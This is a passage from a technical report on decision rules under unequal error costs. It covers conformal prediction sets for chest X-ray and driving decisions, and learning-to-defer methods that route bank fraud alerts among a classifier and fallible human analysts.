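A has the lower total cost if a serious error is given a weight below about 7.7. Between 7.7 and 14.3, both systems are better than people alone, but B is better than A. Above 14.3, A is worse than people alone. For comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of doctors working with AI, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. If each of A's three serious errors had a weight of 8, A would lower the total cost by 19 and B by 20. At 24, A would raise it by 29. The study's weights were chosen because they kept the ranking of AI models stable, so they do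 not show how patients would compare these harms.

A's result rests on only three serious errors in 1,000 cases, so chance could also have affected it. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000. Over that range, if the other figures stayed the same, A's effect could be anything from lowering the total cost by about 31 to raising it by about 131. The clinic would need many more cases to be confident that A raises the total cost.

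The clinic can estimate the change in total cost without either monotonicity assumption by randomly assigning people to work with or without the shortlist and comparing the average cost of their errors. But splitting A's increase of 17 into 62 of harm and 45 of benefit requires an assumption about what each person would have done otherwise. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) illustrates a similar distinction with a medical treatment. If a loss adds separate terms for the outcomes with and without treatment, an ordinary loss with a shifted threshold gives the same decisions, but this equivalence fails when the loss depends on the combination of the two outcomes.

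A weighted harm limit can also reject a system that lowers the total cost. Suppose a third system removes ten serious errors and adds three. It lowers the total cost by 140, but its weighted harm is 0.06 per case, so a limit of 0.05 would rule it out. The limit would protect the three patients whom the system would harm, but it would leave ten others with serious errors that the system would have prevented.

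## Choosing an action from a set of possible diagnoses

A shortlist of diagnoses does not determine what the doctor should do next. If a patient's list contains "healthy" and "mild disease", the doctor can send him home or order another test. The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake would cause, so severity affects the choice of action as well as the prediction.

### The costs of treating a chest X-ray

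In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with a public database of chest X-rays in four categories. They trained a neural network on 70% of the images, used 10% for calibration and tested on the rest. A doctor can take no action, prescribe antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests, and each combination of condition and action has a utility between 0 and 10.

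Wang and Dobriban (2026) repeated the experiment in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*. They subtracted each utility from 10 to get a cost, then made a second version in which severe mismatches cost ten times as much. The table gives the original costs, with the raised ones in brackets where they differ.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
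| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 (100) | 0 | 7 (70) | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 (100) | 7 (70) | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 (90) | 6 (60) | 6 (60) | 0 |

Kiyani and colleagues designed these utilities with ChatGPT as a proof of concept, rather than taking them from doctors or patients. They say that other reasonable values would lead to the same findings. In the original version, the penalty is 6 for testing a healthy person and only 10 for ignoring pneumonia, which matters for the results below.

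### The best worst case in the set

Kiyani and colleagues' rule finds each action's highest cost among the diagnoses in the set, then picks the action for which this cost is lowest. With the original costs, if the set contains "normal" and "pneumonia", the highest cost is 10 for no action, 8 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 6 for more tests, so the doctor orders more tests.

If the true diagnosis is in the set, the cost of the chosen action cannot exceed its highest cost across the diagnoses in the set. Conformal methods can ensure that at least a fraction 1 − α of sets contain the true diagnosis, so the cost stays within this limit for at least that fraction of patients. Like the limits on crash and drug predictions, this guarantee requires exchangeable data but not accurate probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below one half, no other rule based on the set alone can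 guarantee a better result against the least favourable data.

The guarantee does not limit the cost for the remaining patients. Value at risk, a similar measure in finance, is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a small probability. It does not measure how large the excess would be.

Kiyani and colleagues also choose the sets to make the stated worst case as low as possible on average. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of pneumonia. A set with both diagnoses leads to tests and a worst case of 6. A set with only "normal" leads to no action and a worst case of 0, but it omits the true diagnosis 10% of the time. Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, allows more omissions for patients whose stated worst case would improve most, and uses the calibration data to keep the overall omission rate within α.

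An experiment compared Risk-Averse Calibration with the rule the screening clinic used, which chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under a calibrated model. The expected-cost rule had the highest average utility but took no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. At α = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this share to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%.

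Part of this difference comes from the cost table. Suppose a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, and p is the probability of COVID-19. Taking no action has an expected cost of 10p, and testing has an expected cost of 6(1 − p) + 2p, so taking no action has the lower expected cost until p reaches 6/14, or about 43%. With the raised costs, this boundary falls to 6/104, or about 6%. A hospital that considers it reckless to send home a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19 could therefore correct the costs and keep the expected-cost rule, if it trusts the probabilities.

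The risk-averse method lost more average utility in a second experiment, on film recommendations. The utility of recommending a film was the user's rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. At α = 0.05, the method made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users had rated 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15%.

### Counting the diagnoses outside the set

Wang and Dobriban also include the cost of diagnoses outside the set. Let in(a) be the highest cost of action a for any diagnosis in the set, and out(a) its highest cost for any diagnosis outside it. If the truth is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, the highest possible expected cost of the action is

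in(a) + α · max{0, out(a) − in(a)}.

Suppose we know only that the true diagnosis is in the set with probability at least 1 − α. If the costliest diagnosis for an action is outside the set, the action's expected cost is highest when that diagnosis has probability α and the costliest one in the set has probability 1 − α. Otherwise, the expected cost is highest when the costliest diagnosis in the set has probability 1. Wang and Dobriban's rule chooses the action for which this highest expected cost is lowest.

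In the next example, the set contains "healthy" and "mild", and α is 0.05.

| Action | Healthy | Mild | Severe | Worst case in the set | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95 |
| Test | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.15 |

The 2025 rule selects discharge because 1 is less than 2, while the 2026 rule selects the test because 2.15 is less than 5.95. Calculating the opponent's choice directly gives the same figures: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 for discharge and 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.15 for the test.

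Raising the cost of discharging a severely ill patient from 100 to 10,000 would not change the decision under the 2025 rule, because severe disease is outside the set. Under the 2026 rule, the doctor tests whenever that cost is above 24. If the cost stays at 100, she tests whenever α is above 1/96, or about 1%.

This caution can lead to unnecessary tests. The formula assumes that every patient whose diagnosis is missing from the set has severe disease and that every other patient has mild disease. Suppose the true probabilities are 89% healthy, 10% mild and 1% severe. The expected cost is then 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for discharge and 2.03 for testing. The 2026 rule still selects testing, although its expected cost is nearly twice that of discharge.

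### When severe mistakes cost ten times as much

In the X-ray table, the two rules can disagree when the set contains one diagnosis. The 2025 rule then selects the matching action, while the 2026 rule switches to more tests once α is large enough. If the set contains two or more diagnoses, both rules select more tests, at both the original and the raised costs.

| Only diagnosis in the set | Action under the 2025 rule | α above which the 2026 rule orders tests, original costs | α above which the 2026 rule orders tests, raised costs |
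|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No action | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Pneumonia | Antibiotics | 0.60 | 0.045 |
| COVID-19 | Quarantine | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Lung opacity | More tests | Always | Always |

For example, suppose the set contains only "pneumonia". At the raised costs, antibiotics cost 0 if the set is right and up to 70 if it is wrong, so their highest expected cost is 70α. Tests cost 3 if the set is right and up to 6 if it is wrong, so their highest expected cost is 3 + 3α, which is lower than 70α when α is above 3/67, or about 0.045.

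At the original costs, the two rules therefore choose the same action from any given set at any realistic α. This is consistent with Wang and Dobriban's results. They applied both rules to sets from three standard conformal methods and found nearly identical performance.

They also tested each rule with the sets designed for it. Their method, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, had a slightly higher average cost than Risk-Averse Calibration but a lower rate of critical mistakes (taking no action for an ill patient). The two methods' rules give the same action for any given set, so this difference must come from the sets. The expected-cost rule again had the lowest average cost but a much higher rate of critical mistakes.

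Raising the costs separated the methods, as Wang and Dobriban's graphs of 20 random splits of the data show:

- With Risk-Averse Calibration, the average cost rose sharply as α increased, and the rate of critical mistakes stayed about the same as before.
- With Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, the average cost stayed stable and close to that of the expected-cost rule, and critical mistakes almost disappeared.
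- On the sets from standard methods, the 2026 rule had a lower average cost than the 2025 rule from α = 0.05 upwards.

The patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia helps explain the first result. Risk-Averse Calibration still favors reducing his set to "normal", because this lowers the stated worst case from 6 to 0 whether the cost of missing pneumonia is 10 or 100. A larger α allows more such sets, and the cost of sending each ill patient home is now ten times as high. Wang and Dobriban's method includes the possible cost of 100 when designing the sets, which gives a reason to keep both diagnoses.

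But the near-absence of critical mistakes is less impressive at larger values of α. With the raised costs and α above 0.06, the 2026 rule orders tests for every patient, so the X-ray no longer affects the decision. A hospital with limited testing capacity could not follow the rule. Lowering α to 0.02 would make the rule choose the matching action again when a set contains a single diagnosis, but the sets would have to contain the true diagnosis more often, and fewer of them would have only one diagnosis.

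### Stopping or turning on the road

Wang and Dobriban ran a second experiment on BDD100K, a collection of driving images. An object detector estimated whether the road ahead, the space on the left and the space on the right were each occupied, which gives eight possible states. The car could keep going, turn left, turn right or stop, at the following costs.

| Road ahead | Keep going | Turn to a free side | Turn to an occupied side | Stop |
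|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 5 | 65 | 6 |
| Blocked | 60 | 3 | 63 | 2 |

For α up to 0.1, the rules can disagree only if the set includes both states where the road ahead is free and states where it is blocked, but the same side is free in all of them. If that side is the left, the worst-case costs within the set are 60 for keeping on, 5 for turning left and 6 for stopping, so the 2025 rule selects turning left. If the set is wrong and there is a vehicle on the left, the cost of turning could be 65. Under the 2026 rule, turning has a cost of 5 + 60α and stopping has a cost of 6, so the rule selects stopping when α is above 1/60, or about 0.017.

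On the same sets, the 2026 rule had a lower average cost than the 2025 rule from α = 0.03 upwards. Risk-Averse Calibration's average cost began to rise at about the same point. Across all values of α, Wang and Dobriban's full method matched or beat every alternative on average cost, including the expected-cost rule. It also chose collision-causing actions less often than Risk-Averse Calibration did. The researchers set the costs themselves, and the methods chose actions for still images without controlling a car.

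### An average guarantee and an individual decision

Wang and Dobriban's formula holds for a patient if the prediction sets for similar patients contain the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal methods generally guarantee this only on average over all patients. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this limitation and rely on experiments to show that the rule still improves decisions.

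This gap can lead the rule to choose a high-cost action. Suppose 1,000 patients have X-rays, the raised costs apply and α is 0.05. The set contains only "normal" for 200 patients and all four diagnoses for the other 800. If 50 of the 200 have pneumonia or COVID-19, 950 of the 1,000 sets still contain the true diagnosis, as required. For the 200 patients, the 2026 rule calculates the highest expected cost of taking no action as 0.05 × 100 = 5. This is below the cost of 6 for tests, so under the rule all 200 go home. Their actual average cost is 50 × 100/200 = 25.

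Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee still holds in this example because the cost stays within the stated worst case for 950 patients, but their rule also sends the 50 ill patients home. Rafe and Das's single threshold for all drivers had the same weakness. Wang and Dobriban suggest guarantees for separate groups or diagnoses as a next step, and Kiyani and colleagues show how their condition could apply to groups.

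### Making the set more useful

*Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño et al., 2024) changes which diagnoses the set includes and leaves the choice of action to the doctor. A user assigns a cost to each possible set, and the method searches for sets with a low average cost while ensuring that at least a fraction 1 − α of them contain the true diagnosis.

In the simplest case, each label has its own cost and the cost of a set is their sum. For example, every diagnosis on a list might require a test with its own price. If the probabilities are correct, the best sets contain every label for which

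probability of the label / cost of listing it

is above a threshold. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so Cortes-Gomez and colleagues set the threshold on calibration data, which preserves the guarantee.

Listing costs penalize including a label, whereas severity weights penalize missing it. Suppose melanoma has a probability of 10% and a listing cost of 4, while a mole has a probability of 5% and a listing cost of 1. The ratios of probability to cost are 0.025 and 0.05, so the method adds the mole to the list first. If a clinic entered its severity weights as listing costs, the method would tend to drop the most dangerous diagnoses first.

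Other costs depend on how the labels in a set relate to each other. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues count how many disease categories a set includes, since a doctor can plan the next step more easily if all the diagnoses belong to one category. One version of their method adds a penalty for new categories to the usual score and tunes its size on separate data. Another, greedy version orders the labels for each image by repeatedly adding one that has a high probability and keeps the set's cost low. Calibration then determines where the list stops.

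The standard method and the greedy version were both tested on the Fitzpatrick dataset of skin photographs, with α = 0.1. For one patient with squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the standard method listed nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant, while the greedy version listed five, all from one malignant category.

| Data and method | Disease categories per set | Diagnoses per set |
|---|---|---|
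| All 114 conditions, standard | 6.1 | 41.8 |
| All 114 conditions, greedy | 2.9 | 64.2 |
| 49 easier conditions, standard | 4.6 | 17.0 |
| 49 easier conditions, greedy | 3.1 | 29.4 |

The greedy version halved the number of categories on the full data, but its average set contained more than half of all the conditions. The underlying classifier was right only 37% of the time, so even the standard sets were long. The penalty version reduced the number of categories to 5.6 on the full data and 3.3 on the easier conditions.

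The short sets, which would be most useful to a doctor, were less reliable on the full data. According to Cortes-Gomez and colleagues' figures, greedy sets with fewer than ten diagnoses contained the correct one about 78% of the time, compared with 90% for standard sets of that size. Longer greedy sets contained it often enough that the overall guarantee still held. On the easier conditions, the short greedy sets contained the correct diagnosis about 98% of the time. All these comparisons rest on small numbers, with only 122 short greedy sets in the full data.

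They also tested a separate listing cost for each skin condition. The ratio rule reduced the total cost by 30% compared with standard sets, but the costs were random numbers with no medical meaning.

### Guarantees and average performance

The expected-cost rule is included in the next table for comparison.

| Method | What it guarantees | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | The lowest average cost of any rule based on the model's probabilities, if these are calibrated | Best in both X-ray experiments at the original costs, but with many critical mistakes |
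| Kiyani and colleagues | A cost within the stated worst case for at least 1 − α of patients | Less than 5% below the best average utility on X-rays at α = 0.02, but much worse at the raised costs when α is large |
| Wang and Dobriban | A set that contains the truth for at least 1 − α of patients; a limit on expected cost only if this also holds for each kind of patient | Slightly worse than Kiyani and colleagues on X-rays at the original costs, and close to the expected-cost rule at the raised costs |
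| Cortes-Gomez and colleagues | A set that contains the truth for at least 1 − α of patients | Lower set costs, but the greedy version lists more diagnoses |

Kiyani and colleagues' rule is reasonable if a mistake costs little more when the true diagnosis is outside the set than when it is inside, or if the user mainly wants to know how often the cost will stay within a stated limit. When a missed diagnosis can cost a hundred times as much as a test, the rule's guarantee excludes the patients who matter most. Wang and Dobriban's rule suits that case better, but it needs a credible estimate of the worst outcome's cost, because α times that cost can determine the decision for every patient.

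Cortes-Gomez and colleagues did not measure whether their sets lead to better treatment. Kiyani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They adapted the greedy method to their own goal, applied the worst-case rule to its sets, and compared the results with Risk-Averse Calibration. On the X-rays, Risk-Averse Calibration had higher average utility and a better stated worst case at every α they tested.

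## Sending fraud alerts to experts with different error rates

The screening clinic's specialist was always right, so a referral cost only the fee. A bank that refers suspicious account applications to fraud analysts must also account for their mistakes, because analysts accept some fraudulent applications and reject some legitimate ones. The best analyst for an application therefore depends on how many mistakes of each kind each analyst makes.

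### The cost of an expert who can be wrong

Let p be the probability that an application is fraudulent. An analyst's miss rate is the share of fraudulent applications she accepts, and her false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate ones she rejects. The expected cost of deferring to her is

c_r + p · (miss rate) · c_FN + (1 − p) · (false-alarm rate) · c_FP.

If both error rates are zero, the cost is just the fee and the rule is Chow's. Otherwise the system calculates this cost for each analyst, compares it with the cost of accepting or rejecting the application automatically, and chooses the option with the lowest cost.

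Suppose p is 0.1, a miss costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and reviews are free. Analyst A catches 80% of fraud and clears 95% of legitimate applications. Analyst B catches 95% of fraud and clears 80% of legitimate applications.

| Option | Probability of a miss | Probability of a false alarm | Error rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Model rejects | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
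| Analyst A | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.445 |
| Analyst B | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.185 | 0.28 |

A has the lowest error rate at 0.065, followed by the model at 0.10 and B at 0.185. B has the lowest cost at 0.28, followed by A at 0.445 and the model at 0.90. B makes almost three times as many mistakes as A, but very few of them are misses.

Switching from A to B prevents 15% of possible misses but adds 15% of possible false alarms. B is therefore better when p · c_FN is greater than (1 − p) · c_FP, which happens when p is above the clinic's original threshold of 1/21. With these costs, the lowest-cost option changes as follows.

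| Probability of fraud | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3% | Accept automatically |
| 0.3% to 4.8% | Analyst A |
| 4.8% to 44% | Analyst B |
| Above 44% | Reject automatically |

A higher miss cost moved only the lower boundary for the clinic's perfect specialist, but it moves both boundaries when the analysts are fallible. If c_FN rises from 20 to 100, the bank starts deferring at a fraud probability of about 0.06% instead of 0.3%, and it starts rejecting automatically at 14% instead of 44%. The upper boundary falls because even B misses one fraud in 20, so at the higher miss cost, rejecting an application above 14% has a lower expected cost than deferring it.

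The formula needs a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each analyst, but Singh and colleagues use a single rate for both. If the bank put A's and B's overall error rates into the formula, the expected costs would be about 0.19 and 0.54, and it would choose A. If fees are equal, using a single rate always leads the bank to choose the analyst who makes fewer mistakes, whatever the severity weights.

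### Deferral as an extra label

In practice, the bank has to learn p and the analysts' error rates from past cases. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer for this purpose in 2018. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) turned it into a cost-sensitive classification problem by treating deferral as one more label. For a single analyst, the labels are "accept", "reject" and "defer". On each past case, the cost of "defer" is the cost of the decision the analyst made, plus any fee.

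This cost is hard to minimise directly. It stays the same when the system's scores change slightly, then jumps when the decision flips, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust the scores. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real cost. A surrogate is consistent if reducing it to its lowest possible value also leads to the decisions with the lowest expected cost.

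Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate converts the scores for the labels into positive shares s(i) that add up to 1. The loss on a training case is

−Σ (c_max − c(i)) · log s(i),

where c(i) is the cost of label i on that case and c_max is the highest cost of any label. The cheaper a label would have been, the more weight it receives. The next table shows the weights for applications with p = 0.1 when the analyst is B.

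| Past case | Share of cases | Weight on "accept" | Weight on "reject" | Weight on "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, B right | 0.095 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Fraud, B wrong | 0.005 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Legitimate, B right | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate, B wrong | 0.18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average weight | | 0.9 | 2 | 2.62 |

Each label's average weight is 2.9 minus its expected cost (2, 0.9 and 0.28). At the minimum, the shares are proportional to these weights, so the label with the lowest expected cost, here "defer", always gets the largest share. This is why the surrogate is consistent.

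### Why equal-cost methods choose the wrong analyst

If every error counts as 1, the same calculation gives average weights of 0.9 for "accept", 0.1 for "reject" and 0.815 for "defer", so the system accepts the application. This minimises the number of errors, but the expected cost to the bank is 2 instead of 0.28.

Most research on learning to defer started from this 0–1 loss. According to the overview in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, the early guarantees apply to 0–1 loss and later work adapts them. Mozannar and Sontag's general surrogate is consistent for any costs, although their main theorem and most of their analysis concern equal costs. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) extended the result by showing that the same weights make any consistent loss for ordinary classification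 consistent for unequal costs.

A bank can't account for error costs just by moving the threshold of a system trained on 0–1 loss. The system estimates the probability that each analyst is right, here 0.935 for A and 0.815 for B. These probabilities don't show how many of the mistakes are misses, so no threshold on them can recover the costs of 0.445 and 0.28. Applying costs after training, as Elkan and Derner do, works for deferral only if the system has estimated misses and false alarms separately.

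Consistency also assumes unlimited data and no restriction on the functions the system can learn. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several earlier surrogates lack another property, realizable H-consistency. If a limited family of models contains a perfect solution, minimizing a surrogate with this property will find it.

### Adding deferral to a finished model

Retraining a large model for each new expert takes a lot of compute, so some methods leave the model fixed and learn only when to defer. For any loss, the best rule in this post-hoc setting is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*).

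Learning the rule is harder when costs are unequal. Soen and colleagues give each training case two weights, exp(−model's loss/T) and exp(−expert's loss/T), where T is a temperature setting. They train a scorer to tell which weight tends to be larger for a given kind of case. They prove that this can lead to the best decisions for 0–1 loss. For other bounded losses, their guarantee generally allows a gap from the best decisions, and they leave exact results to future work.

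The two analysts show how the gap can matter. Suppose a fixed model has A's error rates, the expert has B's, and T is 0.5 for both, as in Soen and colleagues' main experiments. A correct decision has a weight of 1, a false alarm 0.135 and a miss practically 0. The average weight is 0.94 for the model and 0.84 for the expert, so the system keeps the case, although deferring would lower the expected cost from 0.445 to 0.28. The exponential turns a twentyfold difference in cost into a difference in weight of only 0.135. With T at 10, the expert's average weight is higher than the model's by about 0.0001. These figures were calculated for this report. Soen and colleagues' experiments used image data, with neural networks as the experts.

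*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) handles several experts with a surrogate loss that weights each expert by 1 minus the cost of choosing that expert. The cost can depend on the true label, so it can represent severity. But a common choice, also used in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), is a fixed penalty per mistake plus a fee for each expert. A fixed penalty counts B's misses and false alarms equally, so it cannot express the bank's costs.

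DeSalvo and colleagues mainly aim to reduce the number of expert answers needed for training. Standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case. Their method picks one expert at random for each case and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the remaining candidate rules disagree about the expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which keeps the estimates unbiased. In their experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries.

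### Learning nine analysts from one opinion per alert

Banks usually have only one analyst's decision on each past alert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF for this situation. Most of the team works at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. DeCCaF has three parts:

- A classifier estimates the probability that an alert is fraudulent.
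- A model of human expertise estimates the probability that a given analyst would decide the alert correctly.
- An assigner distributes a batch of alerts among the classifier and the analysts.

A single expertise model covers the whole team. It takes the alert's details and the analyst's identity as inputs, and can also use any score the analyst saw. Each past alert supplies one example, labelled "right" or "wrong". If all analysts struggle with a certain kind of application, the model can learn this from their combined records and still learn individual differences. A separate model for each analyst would have only a ninth of the data.

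DeCCaF trains the classifier separately from the model of the analysts. Mozannar and Sontag prefer to train both together, so that the classifier can specialise in cases the expert handles badly. Charusaie and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, separate training adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the error rate, where d measures the variety of patterns the classifier can fit. That is 10 percentage points for d = 9 and 0.1 percentage points for d = 999. Alves and colleagues reply that a specialised classifier would do badly on the cases meant for analysts, which is a problem when those analysts are off work.

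The classifier and the expertise model both account for costs by weighting their training examples. Each fraudulent example has a weight of 1 and each legitimate one a weight of c_FP/c_FN. The outputs are then weighted probabilities of being right. For the application with p = 0.1, they would be 0.90 for B, 0.85 for A, 0.69 for rejecting and 0.31 for accepting, which is the correct order by cost. However, the bank has to retrain both models whenever it changes the costs. Separate estimates of each analyst's miss rate and false-alarm rate would avoid this.

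### When the best analyst is busy

If B were the best analyst for every alert, the rule so far would send them all to B. Now suppose each analyst can take only one alert, and two arrive with fraud probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3.

| Alert | Analyst A | Analyst B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.445 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| p = 0.3 | 1.235 | 0.44 | 0.7 |

Analyst B is the best choice for both alerts. If B takes the first, the model should reject the second, for a total cost of 0.98. If A takes the first and B takes the second, the total cost is 0.885. The better plan gives the first alert to A, the second-best analyst for it, because B's time is worth more on the second alert.

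Adding a penalty of between 0.165 and 0.26 for using B's time would lead to the same plan. Some methods use a fixed penalty like this to discourage overuse of an expert, but the right penalty changes with each batch and with who is at work. DeCCaF therefore takes the workload limits as an input when it assigns alerts. It uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution meeting a set of conditions, to give each alert to exactly one decision-maker and each analyst the set number of alerts. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from running the solver for more than 60 seconds.

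The solver maximises the sum of the weighted probabilities of being right. (The published formula has "min" by mistake, which Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, corrects to "max".) This minimises cost for one alert but doesn't necessarily do so for a batch, because a weighted probability of error is the expected cost divided by p · c_FN + (1 − p) · c_FP, which varies between alerts. This divisor is 2.9 for the first alert and 6.7 for the second. The costlier plan totals 1.80 and the cheaper one 1.78, so the solver would choose the costlier plan. Multiplying each alert's probabilities by its divisor would correct this, but the published algorithm omits that step. The results below are still valid because they are measured in actual costs, and the correction might improve them.

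Later work models limited time differently. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of deferring depends on the length of the expert's queue and includes the cost of waiting. The method in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns what each agent is good at while assigning work, within long-run limits on how much each agent can take.

### The fraud experiment

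Alves and colleagues used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which about 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert model trained on the first three months flagged suspicious applications in the later months, and the system distributed only these alerts. The alert threshold allowed a false-positive rate of either 5% or 15%. At the 5% setting, the alert model caught about 52% of fraud in the later months. The rest never reached an analyst and is not counted in the costs.

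Alves and colleagues derived their main cost ratio from the alert model. They took the threshold that gives a 5% false-positive rate and used Elkan's formula to calculate the ratio it implies, which treats a miss as about 17.5 times as bad as a false alarm. They also tested ratios of about 88 and 3.5. None of the three is based on a bank's actual losses, and Alves and colleagues acknowledge that a different alert model would give a different ratio for the same task.

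The experiments used nine simulated analysts for each of the six combinations of alert rate and cost ratio. A simulated analyst starts from the true label and reverses it with a probability that depends on the application's details and the alert model's score. The analysts' average costs varied around the classifier's and were capped at 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. Training used about 2,900 decisions per analyst. In the basic test, each analyst and the classifier received a tenth of the alerts, and other tests varied these shares. Because the shares were fixed within each test, the system could choose who decided an alert, but not how many alerts to defer.

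The strongest baseline was the one-vs-all method by Verma and colleagues, adapted to use the same cost weights. It trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each alert to the highest-scoring analyst with time left. The other baselines assigned alerts at random, left all of them to the classifier, or rejected all of them. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, with a miss counted as 1.

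| False-positive rate of alerts | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Reject all | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
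| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report that misclassification cost fell by 8.4% on average, but they don't say which baseline they compared against. The rounded figures in the table give a reduction of about 8.8% relative to one-vs-all, with individual reductions of between 6% and 15%. At the 5% alert rate and the main cost ratio, the cost fell by 0.23 per 100 alerts, which is equivalent to avoiding one missed fraud in roughly every 430 alerts.

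In the first row, DeCCaF's cost was only 1% below that of random assignment, and it beat random assignment in 56% of the 25 test runs and one-vs-all in 52%. With misses weighted at 88, the expertise model was also worse than chance at ranking an analyst's right and wrong decisions. This is probably because these analysts missed fraud in only 0.3% of alerts, which would give about nine misses per analyst in the training data, each with 88 times the weight of a false alarm. The ranking was just as poor at the 15% alert rate, where DeCCaF still cut the cost by 15%. Alves and colleagues note that a system can gain in such cases by choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier.

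The paper does not report the system's accuracy, but the simulated analysts' decisions suggest how accuracy changes with the weights. At the 5% alert rate, the analysts were wrong on 22.5% of alerts when a miss counted 3.5 times as much as a false alarm, and on 30.5% when it counted 88 times as much. But this increase is built into the simulation, which generated a new team to suit each cost ratio.

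### What simulated analysts leave out

The experiment shows that DeCCaF can learn error patterns that follow from an application's recorded details, but not that real analysts' errors have such patterns. An analyst may phone the applicant or recognise an address from an earlier case, and neither would appear in the data. If real errors are less predictable, DeCCaF's advantage over random assignment could be much smaller than in the table.

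*FiFAR* (2023) introduces a related fraud dataset with synthetic experts. It says that synthetic experts cannot replace people and that a system for real use would need real human decisions. It also warns that they may amplify biases, because each detail of an application pushes the probability of error steadily in one direction. DeCCaF's analysts have the same structure. Alves and colleagues made all of them sensitive to the customer's age so that they would be somewhat unfair, but did not study how this affects customers.

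Simulated analysts also do not tire, so they would be as accurate on the last alert of the day as on the first. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) treats controlling the workload as a way to prevent mistakes from fatigue. Real analysts' accuracy can also change over months. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses such changes but counts all errors equally. Pearson tested two systems on the same fraud data under changing conditions. One sends unfamiliar cases to the person with the best average record. If that record counted all errors equally, A would get those cases even when B's decisions cost less.

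The training data are also simpler than a real bank's because each simulated alert went to a random analyst, so all nine saw a similar mix of cases. A real bank may already give its hardest cases to senior staff. If the data omit the reasons for these assignments, a good analyst can look worse than a colleague who receives easy cases.

DeCCaF could create the same problem after deployment. Alves and colleagues warn that it might send the hardest alerts to the best analyst, whose performance record would then suffer. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some random alerts, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data. At the 5% alert rate and the main cost ratio, the error cost per 100 alerts is about 0.6 higher with random assignment than with DeCCaF, so assigning one alert in 20 at random would add only about 0.03.

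## The price of a miss in environmental alerts and kidney allocation

The fraud experiment fixed how many alerts each analyst received, so a higher cost for missed fraud could change who reviewed an alert but not how many alerts the system deferred. Two studies from 2026 let that number vary. One raises the cost of failing to warn about a dangerously warm river, and the other varies the cost of passing over patients on a kidney waiting list.

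### Warm days on the Columbia River

EcoTrust decides whether to act on each prediction from an already trained classifier or send it to a reviewer. Its developers tested it on the Columbia River in North America, where the classifier predicts whether a day will bring thermal stress, defined by a fixed water temperature threshold of 18°C. Water that warm can harm salmon. A miss is a day of thermal stress without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning on a cooler day.

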